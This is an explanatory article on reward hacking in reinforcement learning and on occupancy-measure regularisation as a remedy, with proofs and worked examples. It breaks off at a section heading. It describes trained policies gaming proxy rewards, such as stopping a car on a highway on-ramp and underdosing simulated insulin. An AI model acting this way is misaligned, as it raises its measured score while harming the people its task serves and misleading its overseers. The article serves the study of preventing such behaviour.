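# Preventing reward hacking by constraining the states and actions a policy visits

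## Reward hacking and the distribution of what a policy does

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Reward hacking occurs when the score keeps rising while what the designers care about gets worse. It is hard to prevent by improving the reward function, because designers rarely manage to put everything they care about into one number, and reward functions learned from human judgements often give the wrong score to behaviour unlike anything the judges saw.

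Some remedies for reward hacking keep the flawed reward but limit how far the trained program may move from behaviour that people already trust. The limit usually applies to the program's choices, so that in a given situation it acts roughly as a trusted program would. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, argued for limiting changes in the distribution of situations in which the program ends up. The two limits are equivalent for some systems but very different for others, and a little notation helps explain why.

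### Policies, returns and two kinds of reward

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ an agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on that state and that action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $R(s,a)$ attaches a number to every state-action pair. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less: at $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Laidlaw and colleagues used in their simulators, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The return of a policy is its expected discounted reward,

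$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^t\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights on the time steps sum to one, so the return is a weighted average of the reward per step.

Training searches for the policy with the highest return, so the resulting policy depends on the reward $R$ used to compute that return. The true reward expresses what the designers want, but it is usually unavailable during training, so they train the policy on a proxy reward that is easier to measure or write down.

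*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes an example that later work has often reused. In a simulator, cars from an on-ramp try to merge onto a highway. A learned policy sets the acceleration of the automated cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the others. The true reward favours short commutes. The proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all cars, which seems nearly equivalent. Policies built on small neural networks merged and slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the automated car on the ramp and leave it there. To see why this raises the proxy reward, suppose there are 21 cars, and all of them travel at 20 metres per second if the last one merges. If it stops instead, the other 20 can travel at 24, and the average rises to 22.9 even though the stopped car's passengers never arrive.

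Pan and colleagues tried nine such proxies across four environments. True reward fell in five of the nine as the policies became more capable, and in four of those five it fell abruptly once the policies passed a certain size. Hacking occurred even though proxy and true reward had a strong positive correlation in most of the environments they checked. The one exception was the on-ramp, where the correlation was negative. They also point out that any such correlation depends on which states a policy visits. A proxy can track the true reward closely in ordinary traffic and stop tracking it once a policy creates traffic that no ordinary driver produces.

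*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of the same effect for reward functions learned from human preferences. The learned reward is a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the data. Optimisation favours outputs with a high sum, including some that score high only on the spurious feature. In the paper's two-point example, training lowers the rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

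A precise definition of reward hacking needs a baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as hacking when it earns more proxy reward but less true reward than the trusted policy. Earning slightly less true reward than it could have does not by itself make a policy count as hacking.

### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair:

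$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma)\gamma^t\;\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Here $\Pr_\pi$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at time $t$. The values of $\mu_\pi$ add up to one, so it is a probability distribution. Summing over actions gives the distribution over states alone, $\mu_\pi(s)$.

The expected reward at time $t$ is the sum over all pairs of $R(s,a)$ times that probability. Put this into the formula for the return, exchange the order of the sums, and the result is

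$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

The return is the expected reward under the occupancy measure, so it depends on the policy only through $\mu_\pi$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return under every reward function, including the true one, which designers could not specify. A policy can have a lower true return than a trusted policy only if their occupancy measures differ. The approach is attractive because designers can estimate this difference from recorded behaviour without knowing the true reward.

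A two-state version of the on-ramp makes the calculation easy. The ramp is either open or blocked, and it starts open. At each step the policy blocks it with probability $p$, and once blocked it stays blocked. After $t$ steps the ramp is still open with probability $(1-p)^t$, so the share of time in the open state is a geometric series:

$$\mu_\pi(\text{open}) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(1-p)^t = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

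With $\gamma = 0.99$, a trusted policy that blocks the ramp with probability 0.001 per step has $\mu(\text{open}) = 0.01/0.01099 = 0.910$. A trained policy that blocks it with probability 0.01 per step has $\mu(\text{open}) = 0.01/0.0199 = 0.503$. In this example, the true reward is 1 when the ramp is open and 0 when it is blocked. The proxy, which rewards fast highway traffic, is 0.8 when the ramp is open and 1 when it is blocked.

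| | Ramp open | Ramp blocked | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy, share of time | 0.910 | 0.090 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Trained policy, share of time | 0.503 | 0.497 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Trained share divided by trusted share | 0.55 | 5.5 | | |

The proxy return rises and the true return falls, which is reward hacking as defined above. But in the open state, the two policies take the same action at least 99% of the time.

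### Measuring the distance from a reference policy

The trusted policy in such a comparison is called the reference policy, though some papers call it the "safe" or "base" policy. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that it perform reasonably and not reward hack, so its performance may be well below the best possible. In their traffic experiments, the reference policy imitates the standard model of human driving.

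The last row of the table gives the density ratio, $\mu_\pi(s,a)/\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$, here for states alone. The trained policy spends 5.5 times as much of its time with the ramp blocked as the reference policy does. The two common ways to combine the ratios into one number both average them under the trained policy, but differ in how much weight they give to large ratios.

The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio:

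$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\log\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

For the two ramp policies this is $0.503 \log 0.55 + 0.497 \log 5.5$, or about 0.55. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

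The chi-squared divergence here is $0.503 \times 0.55 + 0.497 \times 5.5 - 1$, or about 2.0. Both it and the KL divergence are zero when the distributions coincide. If the reference policy had kept the ramp blocked 0.9% of the time instead of 9%, the KL divergence would triple to about 1.7, while the chi-squared divergence would rise to about 27. If the reference policy had never blocked the ramp, both would be infinite, because the blocked state would lie outside the support, the set of state-action pairs that the reference policy visits.

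### The penalty that language-model training uses

The best-known method of this family comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that turns a raw language model into an assistant by rewarding responses that people prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the version that became standard. They asked people to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model $r_\theta$ to predict the preferred one, and then trained a language model against the reward

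$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before reinforcement learning. Averaged over the trained model's own summaries, the logarithm is a KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets its price. If the trained model gives some summary 20 times its original probability, then at $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty takes 0.15 off that summary's score. This is a realistic weight: the summarisation experiments in *REBEL* (2024) use 0.05.

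Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the term. It keeps the model exploring and stops it from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs near those the reward model was trained on. Only the second reason concerns reward hacking. They tested the effect of weakening the penalty by training policies at a range of values of $\beta$ and asking people to rate the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this work with the first such penalty, although Stiennon and colleagues cite a 2019 precedent in dialogue systems. Experiments in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) still vary the same coefficient to trace the trade-off between reward and divergence.

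The RLHF term compares what two policies do in the same state. For a policy that acts over many steps, the corresponding action-level penalty averages the divergence between action choices over the states that the trained policy visits:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

An occupancy penalty compares $\mu_\pi$ with $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ instead. Since $\mu_\pi(s,a) = \mu_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the density ratio splits into a state part and an action part. The KL divergence between state-action occupancy measures is therefore the action-level divergence plus the divergence between the state distributions. In the ramp example, an action-level penalty includes only the action part, which is about 0.007, while the state part is about 0.55.

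When a language model answers one prompt with one response, the state is the prompt, and the model has no influence over which prompts arrive. The state part of the occupancy-measure penalty is therefore zero, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two penalties are then the same. On their account, RLHF was already limiting occupancy measures, though not under that name.

### Small doses, large drift

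Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes to study a policy whose actions affect its later states. The policy doses insulin every five minutes. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, and the proxy is the money spent on insulin. (Pan and colleagues had used the same simulator with health risk as the proxy and the cost to a poorer patient as the true reward.) The reference policy imitates a conventional insulin controller.

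Suppose the trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step. This saves money, and because the two policies choose nearly the same dose at each of the day's 288 decisions, the action-level penalty stays small. But glucose depends on the insulin given over the preceding hours, so the shortfalls accumulate, and the patient's glucose rises to and stays at high levels that the reference policy seldom produces. The density ratio at those levels is large, so an occupancy penalty penalizes the trained policy for the time the patient spends there.

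A designer could raise the weight on the action-level penalty until it prevented even slight underdosing, but the same weight would also block equally slight dose changes that would help the patient. The occupancy penalty has a different weakness, because it penalizes unfamiliar states whether they are good or bad. It would penalize a policy that kept glucose steadier than the reference controller ever does. Whether occupancy penalties work in practice depends largely on how often the good unfamiliar states are closer than the bad ones to the states the reference policy usually visits.

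### Where the idea came from, and what tests it

Pan and colleagues had already proposed detecting hacking by measuring how much a policy's action choices differ from those of a trusted policy, and their results showed the limits of comparing actions. On the on-ramp task with average speed as the proxy, a detector based on the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) scored 52.7%, where chance is 50%. The best of their three detectors on that task scored 71.4%.

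The occupancy version first appeared in a paper by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2023), presented as a poster at an International Conference on Machine Learning workshop on learning, control and dynamical systems. The paper has the same title as their later preprint and includes tests in a gridworld (a toy world of squares) and in simulated vehicle control. It already contained their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which is unrelated to the preference-tuning method of the same acronym. ORPO trains a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the two policies' data apart, and uses its output as an estimate of the log density ratio. Researchers had long used occupancy measures in imitation learning, in exploration and in learning from fixed datasets.

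The March 2024 preprint added the pandemic and insulin simulators and relied on KL divergence in its experiments. In the 2025 version at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Laidlaw and colleagues now started from correlated proxies, which correlate with the true reward on the states and actions of the reference policy. Their main theorem used chi-squared divergence, and they added an experiment with language models.

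The evidence is uneven. Proofs hold for any true reward that meets their assumptions, but they concern exact occupancy measures, which no one has for a large system. Simulator experiments can check the true reward directly because the researchers wrote it, but for the same reason they test only hacks that someone already knew about. In the language-model experiment, a reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward and a far smaller one served as the proxy, so the "true" reward there is a better model's score. Work on robots and fixed datasets is indirect evidence, since its constraints mostly guard against errors in predicted outcomes.

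*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the correlated-proxy definition and again estimates occupancy with a discriminator. By contrast, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) presents the most direct challenge so far to this approach. It tests, for ten training runs in each of several gridworlds, whether any penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the reference policy and the hacking policy. In many cases, no such weight existed.

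## A proof that limiting the occupancy measure limits reward hacking

Staying near a reference policy does little to protect the true reward if the proxy is inaccurate even on that policy's ordinary behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, the later version of their paper, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that the proxy and true rewards are correlated on the states and actions the reference policy visits. From this they prove a lower bound on the true return of other policies.

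### Which rewards count as proxies

A definition of reward hacking has to exclude rewards that nobody would call proxies. If designers trained a policy on the negative of the true reward, its true return would fall, but it would be odd to say that the policy had hacked anything. The definition also needs a threshold of true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use the reference policy for both purposes. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the proxy, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ for their standard deviations over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

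$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0.$$

A policy optimised for such a proxy is reward hacking if $J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)$.

The definition puts no restriction on state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, on the assumption that designers choose a proxy with some normal range of behaviour in mind. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, the proxy and true rewards correlated under the reference policy, but training on the proxy alone pushed true reward below the reference policy's. One of the five was the on-ramp task, for which Pan and colleagues reported a negative correlation. The two results need not conflict, because correlations vary with the states visited.

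A learned reward also fits the definition if it is accurate on the reference policy's behaviour. If its mean squared error on that behaviour is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$.

An older definition, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), is much stricter. It calls a pair of rewards hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, this proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than another. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. A policy that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time,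 averages 0.6 on both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 50% of the time, averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless either reward gives all policies the same return. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so policies with equal true return lie on a flat slice through the set of occupancy measures, and policies with equal proxy return lie on another. Unless the slices are parallel, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other.

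Laidlaw and colleagues reject the definition for this reason, and summarise the result as requiring the proxy to be a scaled copy of the true reward. They do not mention an exception that Skalse and colleagues prove, which is that useful unhackable proxies always exist for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike. The exception is not much help in practice, because reinforcement learning usually searches over stochastic policies, and the negative result still holds when the search covers only nearly deterministic or nearly optimal ones. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and conclude that designers must limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation. An occupancy penalty limits the set of policies. Later work, including *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), has adopted the looser definition.

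The gap between proxy and true reward can grow without limit. When a car stops on a ramp, for example, its commute time keeps growing while the average speed stays in its usual range. Laidlaw and colleagues found gaps of this kind in many realistic cases of reward hacking. Such cases violate an assumption from research on robust reinforcement learning, that the two rewards never differ by more than some constant $c$. That assumption would make the problem easy, because no policy's two returns could differ by more than $c$. The best policy for the proxy would then have a true return within $2c$ of the best possible.

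### The theorem and its proof

Their main result, Theorem 5.1, covers every policy $\pi$ that stays within the reference policy's support:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

The left side is the gain in true return over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. Designers want to maximise this gain but cannot compute it. The right side is the gain in proxy return minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and it depends on the true reward only through $r$.

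To prove the theorem, we standardise each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken under the reference policy. We call the results $Z$ for the true reward and $\tilde Z$ for the proxy. Under $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their product has mean $r$. The two gains in the theorem are then $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z]$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde Z]$.

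Next, let $D=\tilde Z-rZ$. Since $rZ$ is the best linear prediction of the proxy from the true reward, $D$ is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. It is large where the proxy is too generous. Its mean under the reference policy is 0, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=1+r^2-2r\cdot r=1-r^2.$$

A policy that hacks the proxy must raise the average of $D$. To see how far it can do so, subtract the average of $D$ under the reference policy, which is zero, and then multiply and divide by $\sqrt{\mu_{\text{ref}}}$:

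$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[D]=\sum_{s,a}(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})\,D=\sum_{s,a}\Big(\sqrt{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\,D\Big)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\text{ref}}}}\right).$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. The squares of the left-hand factors add up to $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[D^2]=1-r^2$. The squares of the right-hand factors add up to $\sum(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})^2/\mu_{\text{ref}}$, which expands to $\sum\mu_\pi^2/\mu_{\text{ref}}-1$, the chi-squared divergence. So

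$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde Z]-r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z]\le\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})},$$

and solving for $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z]$ gives the theorem. The support condition is there because the proof divides by $\sqrt{\mu_{\text{ref}}}$.

The two-state on-ramp from the introduction cannot illustrate this, because its proxy is high exactly when its true reward is low, which makes the correlation $-1$. It needs ordinary congestion as a third state. Suppose that the true reward is 1 when traffic flows freely, 0 when it is congested and $-1$ when the ramp is blocked, while the proxy is 1, 0 and 1.5. The reference policy blocks the ramp 2% of the time. The two rewards agree the other 98% of the time, and their correlation works out at 0.78. (These rewards depend only on the state, and the same proof then works for occupancy measures over states.)

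| | Free | Congested | Blocked | Proxy gain | True gain | Lower bound on true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that relieves congestion | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Policy that blocks the ramp | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.22 |

Blocking the ramp earns three times as much extra proxy reward as relieving congestion, but it takes the policy much further from the reference, with a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of 1.44 compared with 0.20. The bound is also nearly exact for the blocking policy, because it comes close to meeting the condition that makes Cauchy-Schwarz an equality. That condition is that a policy shifts its time towards each state in proportion to how much the proxy overrates it.

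### How large the penalty should be

To turn the bound into a training objective, multiply its right-hand side by $r\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and drop the reference policy's proxy return, which is a constant. This leaves

$$\text{maximise}\quad J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is zero for a perfect proxy and approaches the proxy's standard deviation as the correlation approaches zero. In between it falls slowly:

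| Correlation $r$ | Penalty weight as a multiple of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |

The factor $1/r$ in front of the theorem seems to imply that a worse proxy gives a better guarantee. Lemma A.2 removes this apparent paradox with a second use of Cauchy-Schwarz. The standardised proxy gain of any policy is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the lower bound can never exceed

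$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The fraction is 0.63 at $r=0.9$, 0.27 at $r=0.5$ and 0.15 at $r=0.3$, and for very small $r$ it is about $r/2$. A poor proxy therefore allows only a small guaranteed gain. Laidlaw and colleagues write that the lower bound is "decreasing in r", but this must be a mistake. The ceiling on the guaranteed gain rises with $r$, and so does the bound when the proxy gain and the divergence stay fixed. With the proxy gain and divergence of the policy that relieves congestion, the bound would be 0.12 standard deviations of true reward at $r=0.9$, 0.04 at $r=0.5$ and 0.006 at $r=0.3$.

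The same inequality shows when the theorem guarantees any gain. We can define a policy's efficiency as its standardised proxy gain divided by its $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Efficiency cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if every departure from the reference policy serves to raise the proxy. The bound is positive exactly when efficiency is greater than $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. In the traffic example, this threshold is 0.63. Relieving congestion has an efficiency of 0.96, and blocking the ramp has an efficiency of 0.40. With a proxy of $r=0.3$, the threshold would be 0.95, which few policies could meet. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* contains a tighter bound, but it is positive for exactly the same policies.

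### No loss, but perhaps no gain

The bound is zero for the reference policy, because its proxy gain and its divergence from itself are both zero. A policy that maximises the bound therefore scores at least zero, so its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. In this sense, the penalty provably prevents reward hacking. It does not guarantee that the true return rises, because the policy that maximises the bound may be the reference policy itself.

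In Lemma A.3, Laidlaw and colleagues construct, for every $r$ between 0 and 1, an environment in which no policy makes the bound positive, even though some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards. Their construction at $r=0.5$ can be illustrated with a program that receives two kinds of request. Two thirds are of type A, and the reference policy answers half of these carefully and half carelessly. The rest are of type B, where the choice of answer makes no difference. The true reward is 1 for a careful answer to A, $-1$ for a careless one and 0 for B. The proxy reward for the same three cases is 1, 0 and $-1$.

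A policy that always answers type A carefully gains 0.67 in true return and 0.33 in proxy return. But its efficiency is 0.5, below the threshold of 0.87 at this correlation. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the policy loses no more than 0.60 standard deviations of true return, when it actually gains 0.82. Every smaller step towards careful answers has the same efficiency, so an algorithm that maximised the bound would leave the reference policy unchanged.

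The proxy in this example gives the better answer a higher reward wherever there is a choice. Its correlation with the true reward is low because it underrates type B, but a policy can't exploit that mistake because it can't change how often type B arrives. A single number for the proxy's error doesn't distinguish mistakes that a policy could exploit from harmless ones like this. Reward models trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt are likely to make such harmless mistakes, because their training data doesn't compare answers across prompts. When each prompt gets one response, a designer could subtract each reward's average for that prompt under the reference policy, for both the proxy and the true reward, before computing $r$. This would raise $r$ from 0.5 to 1 in the example.

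Lemma A.4 gives the opposite case, that for every $r$ there is some environment in which the bound can be positive and maximising it produces the best policy under the true reward. The paper's example works only for $r$ above 0.5, because its chi-squared term includes just one of the two actions whose frequencies change. The lemma is still true, as a modified version of the request example shows. In this version, the proxy matches the true reward on type A, with 1 for a careful answer and $-1$ for a careless one. The proxy gives 0 to all type-B requests, while their true reward varies equally above and below 0 for reasons that the program cannot influence. Always answering type A carefully has an efficiency of 1 however low this variation makes the correlation, so the bound is positive.

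It is hard to say in general which case a given environment resembles, so Laidlaw and colleagues rely on their experiments for evidence that the bound can be positive in practice. But an increase in true return does not show that the bound is positive, because the policy that answers carefully in the Lemma A.3 example raises true return a good deal while its bound stays below zero.

The final policy's quality also depends on the reference policy. By Corollary A.1, if the reference policy is within $\epsilon$ standard deviations of the best achievable true return, the learned policy falls short of that return by at most $\epsilon$ minus the bound, in the same units. If the reference policy is mediocre, $\epsilon$ is large, and the corollary guarantees little beyond the true return not getting worse.

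### Rare states and an unknown correlation

The theorem gives no protection for state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits. If human drivers never blocked the ramp, the proxy could be wrong about a blocked ramp by any amount without affecting $r$. The exact penalty is infinite for such pairs and would keep the policy away from them, but training algorithms use an estimate of the penalty, which can be finite. In the experiments of *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, policies trained with ORPO still visited pairs that the reference policy did not, because the discriminator had received too few updates to estimate the density ratio accurately.

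The penalty weight depends on $r$, and calculating $r$ requires some values of the true reward. People could rate a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, which is a much smaller task than writing down the true reward. But the estimate can be badly wrong when the two rewards differ only in rare states. In the traffic example, they differ only when the ramp is blocked, and a sample of 50 independent moments has a 36% chance of including no blocked ramp. The estimated correlation would then be 1 and the penalty weight zero, so training would go ahead with no constraint.

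If a designer knows only that the correlation $r$ is positive and assumes the worst case, the theorem still guarantees no improvement. As $r$ approaches zero, the weight approaches $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, and at that weight no policy can score higher than the reference policy, because efficiency never exceeds 1.

In their simulator experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried chi-squared weights from 1 down to 0.01 times $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and reported the one that gave the most true reward, rather than setting the weight from a measured correlation. Choosing the weight this way is impossible when the true reward is unknown. On the traffic task, the best weight for the state-action penalty was 0.2 times $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, which the formula would give for a correlation of 0.98. The experiments therefore test the form of the penalty more than the formula for its weight.

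Optimising a proxy freely remains dangerous even when the proxy is more accurate. If human drivers in the traffic example blocked the ramp 0.02% of the time instead of 2%, the proxy's mean squared error would be only 0.5% of the true reward's variance, and its correlation with the true reward would be 0.9975. A policy trained on the proxy alone would still block the ramp as much of the time as it could.

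The theorem's penalty still works after this change. The weight falls from 0.32 to 0.035, but for a policy that blocks the ramp an extra 20% of the time, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ rises from 1.4 to 14. The penalty, which is their product, goes from 0.46 to 0.50, still more than the proxy gain of 0.30. However, the designer now has to know $r$ very precisely. An estimate of 0.9999 would make the penalty a fifth of its correct size, and the proxy gain from blocking the ramp would again exceed it.

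Recent theory on language-model training describes the same difficulty in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data on which a reward is accurate represent the policies that training might produce. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret of training with a KL penalty, using the learned reward's error on the labelled data and a coverage factor. Regret here is the shortfall from what the same training would achieve with the true reward. If rewards are bounded, so is the error, but the coverage factor "could be arbitrarily large", so a low error on the data does not ensure a low regret, even with the KL penalty. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) also derives regret bounds from reward error and coverage, again using Cauchy-Schwarz. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) measures coverage by the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, the same divergence that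 appears in Theorem 5.1.

These results are compatible with Theorem 5.1 because they use a different baseline. Regret compares the trained policy with the policy that training on the true reward would have produced, so the data must also cover good behaviour that the trained policy may never show. Theorem 5.1 compares the trained policy only with the reference policy, so the distance between the two is enough. That distance must be between occupancy measures, because Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action choices cannot give the same guarantee in general.

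## What a KL penalty on actions does and does not guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues prove this negative result, their Theorem A.5, with a counterexample that works against far more than the KL penalty. It covers every action-level penalty built from an f-divergence, which is any measure of the difference between two distributions that has the form

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x Q(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)$$

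for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Taking $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the KL divergence, and $f(u)=u^2-1$ gives the chi-squared divergence. Taking $f(u)=|u-1|/2$ gives the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions.

A designer can form the penalty by applying any strictly increasing function $g$ with $g(0)=0$ to the average f-divergence between action choices, and then subtract it from the proxy return. For example, $g$ could multiply the divergence by a positive weight of any size, or take its square root as the penalty in Theorem 5.1 does. For every such penalty and every correlation $r$ between 0 and 1, there is an environment with an $r$-correlated proxy in which some policy scores better than the reference policy on the penalised objective but worse on true reward (Theorem A.5).

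### A counterexample with four states

The environment has four states, and the rewards depend only on the state. An agent that starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ stays there whatever it does. From the good state, $s_3$, it can stay or move permanently to the bad state, $s_4$. With $r=0.5$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the starting probabilities are 0.375 each for $s_1$ and $s_2$, 0.24875 for $s_3$, and 0.00125 for $s_4$.

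| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference policy's share of time | Altered policy's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| $s_2$ | −1 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| $s_3$ (good) | 1 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| $s_4$ (bad) | −1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.167 |

The reference policy leaves the good state with probability 0.01 per step, and the altered policy with probability 0.02. The geometric series from the on-ramp example gives the share of time each policy spends in the good state. For a policy that leaves with probability $p$, this share is $0.24875\times 0.01/(0.01+0.99p)$, which is 0.125 for the reference policy and 0.083 for the altered one.

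Under the reference policy, both returns are 0, both rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the rewards is $0.375+0.375-0.125-0.125=0.5$. The altered policy moves about 4% of its time from the good state to the bad one, which raises its proxy return by 0.083 and lowers its true return by the same amount.

The two policies' action probabilities differ only in the good state, where the KL divergence between them is $0.98\log(0.98/0.99)+0.02\log 2$, or 0.0039. The altered policy spends 8.3% of its time there, so the average divergence over time is 0.00033. A penalty proportional to this average outweighs the proxy gain only if its weight exceeds about 254.

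Even that weight only makes the penalty equal to the altered policy's proxy gain. The policy that maximises the penalised return at a weight of 254 leaves with probability 0.014, and its true return is 0.043 below the reference policy's. Raising the weight further shrinks the loss but never removes it, because for a small change in $p$ the proxy gain is proportional to the change and the KL divergence to its square. A policy that leaves with probability 0.011 loses only 0.012 of true return, but the weight would have to be about 2,000 for the penalty to exceed its proxy gain.

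The occupancy penalty of Theorem 5.1 exceeds the proxy gain from the altered policy without any tuning. The square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures is 0.168. The theorem's weight at this correlation is 0.866, so the penalty is 0.145, compared with a proxy gain of 0.083. The penalty also exceeds the gain from every smaller change, because the square root of chi-squared shrinks only in proportion to the change.

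The example is artificial. All of the positive correlation comes from $s_1$ and $s_2$, where the policy has no influence, and the proxy is exactly backwards in the two states where the policy's choice matters. But Laidlaw and colleagues keep the standard deviation of both rewards at 1 throughout, so the result does not come from multiplying the rewards until they swamp the penalty.

### Why the length of the horizon matters

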